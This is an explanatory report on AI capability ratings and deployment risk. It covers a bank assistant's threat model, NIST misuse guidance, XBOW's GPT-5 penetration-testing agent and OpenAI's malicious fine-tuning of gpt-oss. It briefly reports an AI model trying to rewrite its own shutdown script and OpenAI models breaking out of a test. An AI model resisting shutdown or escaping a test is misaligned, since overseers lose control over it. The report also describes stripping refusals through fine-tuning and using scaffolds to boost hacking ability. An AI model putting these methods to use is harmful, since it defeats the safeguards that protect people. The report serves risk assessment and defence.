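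The cybersecurity rating is a poor guide here because it measures how well the model attacks other systems, and a model can be good at that and still be easy to fool. The bank can protect customers without making the model harder to fool, for example by sending a code to the customer's phone before any address change. The bank should then test whether the address stays the same even when the assistant falls for the note.

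The rating matters more for unauthorized actions. The assistant issues refunds through internal software, which may have flaws that nobody fixed because only employees could reach it. A model rated High may be able to find and exploit such flaws. If it can send any request to the refund software, the bank should assume that it might get past a limit, especially after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July. The bank can instead restrict the assistant to three fixed actions and enforce the $50 limit in the refund software. With no way to run code or explore the network, the model would have little opportunity to use its hacking ability.

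The bank might also overlook people who use its chat window to get hacking help unrelated to banking. The rating is directly relevant to them because the developer measured the ability they want. The supplier's filters still check these requests, but the bank can also add its own filter for subjects other than banking and measure how many such requests get an answer.

### What the misuse guidance asks of each company

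The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered AI 800-1, addresses misuse by users such as someone looking for hacking help. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be made to perform, very well at tasks that pose serious risks to security or public safety. The institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AI 800-1 is guidance on a type of risk rather than a profile of the main framework.

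AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, including cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. It doesn't cover an honest mistake about a loan fee, and most likely doesn't cover the theft of one bank card, so it addresses only a small part of the bank's problem.

The guidance is addressed mainly to the original developer, but it suggests work for everyone else in the supply chain:

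| Organization or person | Suggested role |
| --- | --- |
| Original developer | Anticipate misuse, test the model, add safeguards in proportion to the risk, monitor use, and publish the steps that downstream firms should take |
| Cloud provider | Protect the model's weights from theft |
| Model hosting platform | Set terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor and report it |
| Firm that adapts a model, builds an application or deploys it | Start from the developer's information and manage the risks specific to its own deployment |
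| App store or other distribution platform | Set terms of service, and add safeguards to models that people can use directly on the platform |
| Outside evaluator | Complement the developer's tests and help set standards for audits |
| Academic researcher | Develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk |
| Government agency | Study sensitive risks in classified settings and enforce the law |
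| User or member of the public | Report misuse and flaws in models |

The bank is a deployer, so the guidance directs it mainly to the practices on safeguards and monitoring. It could use the developer's High rating as the "starting point" that AI 800-1 describes. A sensible next step would be to write a threat profile, NIST's name for a threat model. The profile for the chat window might describe a petty criminal who wants help breaking into a small company's server and hopes that nobody monitors the bank's help desk for such requests.

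The bank would then estimate marginal risk, which the High rating doesn't measure. This is the risk that its assistant adds to what attackers can already do. The same criminal could open an ordinary account with an AI company, so the assistant adds little unless it is easier to misuse or harder to trace. That could happen if the bank lets people chat without logging in and sends all their requests through one account.

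The guidance also suggests testing the model without safeguards, the model with them, and the finished product. Normally only the developer can test the model without safeguards, while the bank is best placed to test the finished product. The bank's testers should know at least as much about the product as an attacker would. They should also allow for attackers with more time or skill than they have, either by making the task easier for themselves or by leaving a margin of safety.

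NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. According to NIST, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the expanded advice for the supply chain but asked NIST to add a recommendation on risk thresholds. Under the current draft, each organization decides how much misuse risk it will tolerate, so the bank cannot look up what a High rating requires it to do.

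### Whether safety is a property of the model

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and has its own view of how to classify the assistant. Its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), was published on November 4, 2026, and covers ordinary banking uses of AI, including customer service. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but gives them an idea of what examiners may ask.

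Under this framework, a bank may classify an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the power to change addresses could put the bank's assistant in a higher risk class even if its model had no hacking ability.

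Two years earlier, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They made the same point about biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about bioengineering in general. And a propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterward.

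They concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They predicted that refusals based on too little context would both miss harmful uses and block harmless ones.

OpenAI's experience with cyber defenders supports the second half of that prediction. Its default safeguards block most of the defenders' legitimate exploit work, and OpenAI relaxes those safeguards only after checking who the user is, which could not be determined from the request.

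Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also excluded overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from the argument and said that studying models makes sense there. Bad advice about a loan seems similar, so their essay gives the bank no reason to skip testing the model's accuracy. A general test would not cover the bank's own fees, however.

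Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation similarly asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and gave chatbots as an example of the latter.

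Mass-casualty weapons are a good case for testing the model itself. A model that can't work out why a virus culture failed can't help a novice do so, whether it runs in a bank's chat window or on a terrorist's laptop. The model can't contribute to that harm without the ability, and a developer can test for it before knowing who will build what. Waiting to see how people use the model would be a bad way to find out, because thousands of lives may be at stake.

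The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasons similarly in AI 800-1. It suggests that developers start with inexpensive tests that could show a model lacks a dangerous ability, and move on to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

However, this argument has limits. The model needs this ability to contribute to a weapon, but a skilled group might build one without any model. A negative test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do once a downstream firm adds tools or training. A positive result does not establish how likely an attack is, because the attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and a way to spread the agent. AI 800-1 notes that controls on physical materials may matter far more than the model.

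Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted people to test for dangerous abilities, as an early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, so that defenders could prepare. They preferred outside testers because a developer that builds the best possible attack tool may have to admit that it is releasing a model that can be used for attacks. These tests have much the same purpose as a capability threshold. The main difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to the results mostly with defenses outside the model, while OpenAI uses them to choose safeguards for the model and the service around it.

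Some of the essay's factual judgments are out of date. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models that automate the search for software vulnerabilities posed low marginal risk. Frontier models now find previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. This makes early warning more valuable and gives a careless deployer more reason to worry, but the phishing example still holds because a better model still has no access to what is behind the link.

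For the bank, the argument from context is stronger. None of its four main risks requires a model that can hack, and a weaker model might well give more wrong advice. If its supplier switched to a model rated below High, the bank could worry a little less about flaws in its refund software, but it would still have to ask the new model the same 3,000 questions.

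## An agent built around another company's model: XBOW and GPT-5

The bank prevented the use of its model's hacking ability by giving it three fixed actions and no way to run code. XBOW, a security company, builds its product on that ability. It sells an automated penetration tester, an AI agent that, with the client's permission, looks for flaws in the client's web applications and proves them by breaking in. XBOW builds the scaffold around models from other companies.

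OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and rated it below High for cybersecurity. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that XBOW's agent did far better with GPT-5 than with any earlier model. If both companies were right, a customer took about a week to get much more hacking capability out of GPT-5 than its rating might suggest.

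### What each company tested

OpenAI gave GPT-5's main reasoning version a Linux machine with common hacking tools and software for running commands. It tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or website to retrieve a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor, o3. OpenAI also built five simulated network attacks and ran each 30 times, and GPT-5 completed none of them without hints.

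Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, saw more progress in its tests, where GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. Overall, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. The firm concluded that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

XBOW compared GPT-5 with its previous best engine, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini:

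| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated a demonstration from the Black Hat security conference, in which its agent had attacked live targets from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to report flaws. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

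XBOW sells this agent and chose the benchmark and targets itself, so it had the motive and opportunity to present good numbers. A bigger problem is that the test doesn't measure what XBOW's scaffold adds. XBOW kept the scaffold the same and changed the model, which shows that GPT-5 beat Sonnet and Gemini inside XBOW's agent. Measuring the scaffold's effect would have required running GPT-5 on the same targets with and without it. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 tools and 12 attempts in its own tests, so XBOW's post is wrong to imply that OpenAI tested the model "in isolation".

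OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini, so their results would not conflict if o3 also beat Sonnet and Gemini inside XBOW's agent. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", which suggests it did not, but they give no figures. If they are right, two models that scored equally on OpenAI's tests performed very differently in a customer's product, and no one could have predicted that from the system card.

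XBOW suspects that GPT-5's skill with the command line partly explains the agent's performance. GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and, depending on the results, started the attack in the same step. DeepSeek R1, an earlier reasoning model, once reasoned for many minutes before sending the website a single request, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong.

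The tasks also differed. OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, and its simulated attacks could require moving from one machine to another. XBOW's agent looks for flaws in web applications. A model could easily be good at finding such flaws and still fail to take over a network.

XBOW's results provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. They are more relevant to the alternative condition for a High rating, automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, because the agent found and exploited flaws in live systems. Whether those flaws were operationally relevant depends on how serious they were and how well the targets were defended, but XBOW's figures only count successes. De Moor and Ziegler said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment.

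### How a scaffold gets more out of a model

Human testers use browsers and Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web traffic. Both are hard for language models to operate, so XBOW built replacements that take and return text. Some of XBOW's agents specialize in one class of vulnerability, while a coordinator decides which leads to follow and tracks what they have found out about the target.

An agent needs memory for long jobs because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a research agent that keeps a task list and notes. ARTEMIS works in sessions, and at the end of each one it summarizes its progress, clears the model's context and continues from the summary. It ran for 16 hours on a job that Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent,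 marked as finished in under 20 minutes.

A model may describe a convincing vulnerability that doesn't exist, and XBOW (2026) argues that a finding nobody can reproduce is only a hypothesis. XBOW's validator agents therefore try each exploit before the system reports it, which also makes repeated attempts much more valuable.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of exploiting a certain flaw on each attempt, and a checker recognizes success whenever it happens. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

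| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

At $10 per attempt, 45 attempts would cost at most $450. Without a checker, the user would not know which of the 45 reports, if any, was correct.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that the 45th has the same 5% chance as the first even after 44 failures. In practice, a model often fails for the same reason each time. Suppose the model can exploit half of the flaws on 10% of attempts and the other half never, which averages to 5%. After 45 attempts at each flaw, it would have exploited only about half of them, and further attempts would hardly help.

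In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on a public set of 104 web challenges that XBOW had released. Codex solved 70 challenges in each run and 81 different challenges across the two. The expected total would have been about 93 if every challenge had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent.

The checker can also be wrong. If it accepts 2% of failed attempts in the 5% example, more than a quarter of the findings it accepts will be false. XBOW's own validator wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's findings about cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. ARTEMIS also has a module for checking findings, but only 55% of its GPT-5 version's submissions were valid.

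Repeated attempts can't fully explain XBOW's results, because OpenAI's scoring allowed 12 attempts and XBOW's 70% and 23% come from single runs. But OpenAI's scores of zero don't show that GPT-5 would keep failing with more attempts. If it had a 3% chance per trial of completing one of the simulated network attacks, it would fail all 30 trials about 40% of the time. A customer who ran 100 trials would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

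### How large the gains are

The idea that a model can improve without costly retraining predates these agents. Davidson and colleagues made the case in 2023, when most scaffolds were much simpler. More recent research allows comparisons between agents that use the same model:

| Test | Model | General or simpler agent | Specialized agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live university network (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | CyAgent 19.4 points, Codex 38.6 points | ARTEMIS 53.2 points |
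| Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | CyAgent 45.9% | ARTEMIS 48.6% |
| XBOW's 104 public challenges (Dhakal and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Codex 67.3% | MAPTA 76.9% |
| XBOW's 104 public challenges (Dhakal and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Codex 79.8% | PentestGPT V2 85.0% |

The university network had about 8,000 machines, and the researchers also recruited ten security professionals to attack it. They awarded points for how serious each flaw was and how much skill it took to find and exploit. When all three agents ran GPT-5, ARTEMIS outscored five of the professionals, Codex outscored two and CyAgent outscored none. The scores come from very few runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a nearly threefold difference between agents using the same model is hard to attribute to luck alone.

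On Cybench, however, ARTEMIS had no real advantage. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because their scaffold helps a model plan and carry out long tasks but adds no security knowledge. Much of the work on a large network is finding the right place to look, which a capture-the-flag challenge already provides. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once.

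A developer that relies on capture-the-flag tests could therefore try a better scaffold, see no improvement and conclude that scaffolds barely matter for its model. A customer using the same scaffold on a real network might find that it does matter.

In Dhakal and colleagues' comparison, specialized agents scored only 5 to 10 percentage points higher than plain Codex, which is a reason not to overstate the effect. Adding security instructions to Codex made it perform worse. Switching Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, without any specialized scaffold, raised its average score from 67.3% to 92.3%. The 5 to 10 point difference is approximate, because they took the specialized agents' scores from other papers instead of rerunning those agents, and about 40 of the challenges needed repairs before they would run. Their work also covers single web applications, where Lin and colleagues' results suggest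 the gains would be small.

A customer can sometimes get better results from a model just by spending more, without a cleverer scaffold. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as typical tests allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which a company like XBOW can easily afford.

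AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete security tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system rose with the token budget and showed no sign of leveling off. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, because a model needs some way of managing its memory to use 50 million tokens.

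Extra scaffolding can also make up for a weaker model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched the leading ones but needed more scaffolding from its user. A customer that picks a lower-rated model may therefore build a product that performs like a higher-rated model.

All of this evidence is about hacking, where an agent can run an exploit and immediately see whether it works. AISI found that extra computation helped much less on a set of health questions, where every model soon stopped improving. A scaffold probably adds less to a biology assistant, whose user may wait days to learn whether a cell culture survived. XBOW's experience therefore gives more reason to doubt a cybersecurity rating than a biology rating.

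### Whether the developers' margin is large enough

OpenAI had warned in GPT-5's system card that its cyber results were likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could substantially increase performance. De Moor and Ziegler quoted that sentence and presented their work as a demonstration of it. In its framework, OpenAI also treats test results as lower bounds and commits to watching for better elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. A report like XBOW's could prompt such a reassessment.

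Google says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it seeks to test models with enough scaffolding and computation to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a dangerous level, and describes the gap between the alert and that level as a safety buffer. Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. This is true of XBOW, whose business depends on getting models to hack well.

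These policies work only if the margin between a model's test results and the threshold is larger than what a customer can add. Neither company says how large that margin is, but later scores suggest that GPT-5's was wide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's models went from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 76% in November, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI still had not rated any model High for cybersecurity. A scaffold that doubled GPT-5's score would have raised it to 54%, well short of the score of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI also placed below the threshold.

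So OpenAI was probably right not to rate GPT-5 High. The comparison offers limited reassurance, though, because it uses capture-the-flag scores, and Lin and colleagues found that the scaffold made little difference to those. GPT-5 might have come closer to the threshold on a live network, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

A model just below a threshold is a harder case. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Measured gains from scaffolds range from almost nothing to nearly threefold depending on the task, so no fixed allowance for them would suit every product. If OpenAI always allowed for the largest gain, it would rate as High many models that no customer could make dangerous.

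OpenAI can instead rate a model High early. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes High as a conservative deployment choice that early-warning scores may trigger before anyone has demonstrated the full ability. The tests have also become more like XBOW's work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* stresses that its newest tests use real products with no planted flaws or set route to an exploit.

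OpenAI's leading models are now rated High or Critical, so a customer using a High-rated model might wonder whether its own agent could reach the Critical threshold. That threshold covers a model with tools, so a customer that supplies better tools than OpenAI's testers had changes one of the conditions of the test.

### What agent makers disclose

If a developer's rating can miss what an agent adds, a buyer would want to see tests of the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tests in public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct that information. No later edition appears to have come out.

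Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Outside China, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used their own models. Nine of the agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers, so the rating of the underlying model can change when a customer switches models.

The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent, as opposed to the model, for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. None of the firms that built an agent on another company's model had published such an evaluation.

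Some of these firms may have run tests and kept the results private, since the index relies on public information and only four companies sent substantive comments. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, however, that developers are "much more forthcoming" about what their agents can do. Business software makers tend to treat safety as data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI models, but it did not publish the method or results. A test like that would show whether an attacker can get into the agent, but not what the agent could help an attacker do elsewhere.

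Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. They say the problem arises because the company that supplies the platform can't foresee every use, and the business that deploys the agent can't inspect the model. One advantage of relying on a few models is that evaluators can concentrate on understanding them.

The index excludes agents made for a single field, including XBOW's, so its findings may not apply to security companies. XBOW publishes results, but they measure how well its product works. For example, XBOW (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5 missed 75% fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5 on the company's benchmark. Such a figure helps a penetration testing company sell its product and is also evidence of a dangerous ability, but XBOW has no obligation under OpenAI's framework to treat it as evidence of danger.

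XBOW published its GPT-5 results after the model was already on sale. For GPT-5.5, it was among a small group of companies with early access, and it spent a couple of weeks running the model inside its agent (XBOW, 2026). If OpenAI collected results from such companies before rating a model, it would learn what at least one skilled customer can add to the model while there was still time to change the safeguards.

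## Open weights that others will fine-tune: gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, retrain and run on their own machines. OpenAI could have tightened the filters on GPT-5 if XBOW's results had alarmed it, but it can't filter requests to copies of gpt-oss that other people run. Before the release, it therefore had to judge whether a version that somebody else might make would reach one of its capability thresholds.

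Developers of open models had usually estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this covers only the released version. An attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, or to get better at something dangerous. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used both kinds of retraining on gpt-oss, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result.

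### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialized data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could continue training gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. That limit makes sense because someone who could build such a model wouldn't need gpt-oss.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, who could download a dangerous version of the model if one capable group made it and posted it online. Novices could not do the fine-tuning themselves, since even assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded group willing to share its work.

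The researchers took a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers then trained the model to answer specialist questions with the help of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it hacking tools and 264 capture-the-flag challenges to practice on, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

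Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. If gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what attackers could already download.

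### What the training changed

The biology results varied by test:

| Test | Expert mark | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about the stages of making a weapon | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
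| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the experts' score. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had created training data for that skill.

SecureBio contributed four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results are less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model that matched o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

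After the cybersecurity training, scores on the professional challenges were slightly higher, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals couldn't help, and the browser didn't help much either. The model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from mismanaging time, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

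The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live network would probably attract attention.

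OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the help with biology available from open models but would not substantially advance it, and that the marginal risk was small. Their study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models, which also involved threat models and safeguards.

### Budget, data and the methods of 2025

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang were among the outsiders who gave feedback on the work. The published paper describes several weaknesses, most of which could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is.

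The training data was fairly small and had gaps. It covered cryptography challenges well, for example, but included no real zero-day exploits. The scaffolds were basic, and better ones can greatly improve results on long tasks, as ARTEMIS did on the university network. The researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient attacker might collect better data, build better scaffolds and put those documents back.

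Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, but compared it with Chinese models they had not retrained. An attacker could retrain those models too, so the true difference between gpt-oss and what was already available was probably smaller than the one they measured.

Comparing a model only with its rivals also lets small improvements add up unnoticed. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology is meant to prevent this. Wallace and colleagues raised the problem themselves and wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

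The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since August 2025, but attackers now have better resources for improving the model. The researchers trained it using solutions from a stronger model, a precursor of o3. An attacker today could try to collect solutions from far more capable models. Newer models also handle long tasks much better, so the methods used to train them might correct some of the behaviors that hurt gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. We can't tell from the 2025 experiment how much either change would help.

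The comparison with o3 is also dated. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since rated models High and even Critical in that category. Its claim about gpt-oss may still be true, but the evidence for it comes from an experiment that used 2025 methods.

The marginal risk has probably fallen since then, because an attacker who wants an open model can now choose a newer one and would have less reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss.

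A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model if it revises the model's rating. If OpenAI now found that gpt-oss could reach High, it could warn people and stop distributing the models, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The decision to release weights therefore has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and they called for research into models that resist harmful retraining.

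### How safeguards disappear

Making a hosted model available for download removes some of its protection even before anyone retrains it, because the classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay on the developer's servers.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, according to the Chinese technology report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). In one test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's protections and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company that runs the downloaded model should expect behavior closer to the 40% figure unless it adds its own protections.

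The refusals that a developer trains into a model come with the weights but are easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of them without harming the model's general abilities, and earlier researchers had done the same to other open models with simpler methods. People regularly publish "uncensored" versions of open models, so a downstream firm may download one without noticing that the refusals are gone.

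A firm can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models, including the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model, on ordinary, harmless instruction data and found that the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Deliberately harmful data had a larger effect. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

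Suppose an insurer trains gpt-oss on 20,000 conversations between its staff and its customers. The staff were almost always trying to help, so the data contains very few refusals. The insurer can check whether this weakened the model's refusals by sending it the same 500 harmful requests before and after the training. If the model complied with 10 before and 90 after, the insurer needs to add examples of refusals to the training data, put a filter in front of the model, or both.

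This accident wouldn't affect OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss, because the researchers tested the model with its refusals already removed. It could still cause harms well below OpenAI's severity floor, such as a chatbot helping a customer write a convincing false claim. The same accident would be much more serious with a model rated High, because the refusals would have been protecting people from a severe danger.

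### How ability grows

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without teaching it anything new. A model that could answer 60% of the questions but refuses half of them at random scores 30%. Training it to stop refusing doubles its score without adding any knowledge. To separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of new knowledge, testers need a version trained only to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues made one for their experiments.

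A modifier that skips this step could mistake a loss of refusals for new expertise, or miss new expertise because the model still refuses to answer.

Legitimate training can also add dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues note that this could happen as a byproduct of teaching a model general science or cybersecurity. For example, a company that trains a model to troubleshoot vaccine production is teaching it to work out why a virus culture failed, a skill a weapon maker might also want. Training on the insurer's conversations is much less likely to have this effect.

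OpenAI's later security models suggest that specialized training can achieve more than it did for gpt-oss. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at building Linux exploits. But GPT-6 Cyber is also from a newer generation, and OpenAI trains its security models to refuse less, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from specialized training.

A developer might prevent some of these gains by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally at biology, whereas gpt-oss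 should have done worse if the reduction had worked.

The researchers saw a possible benefit in this result, because if half the data made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. They also listed the missing documents among the reasons their test might have underestimated the model. Both can be true, because having fewer general biology texts is different from lacking the few documents that matter most.

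More thorough filtering may do better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text and kept their other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. That is a serious limitation for a model like gpt-oss, which can browse the web. Browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology experiment.

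### OpenAI's and Google's rules for modified models

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reassesses a model when a change such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights makes the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. It also reassesses updated or distilled models whose abilities have increased unexpectedly. (A distilled model is usually a smaller one that learns from a larger model's output.)

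A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning, or quantizing a model below High. Quantizing means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Under the footnote, these new models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly.

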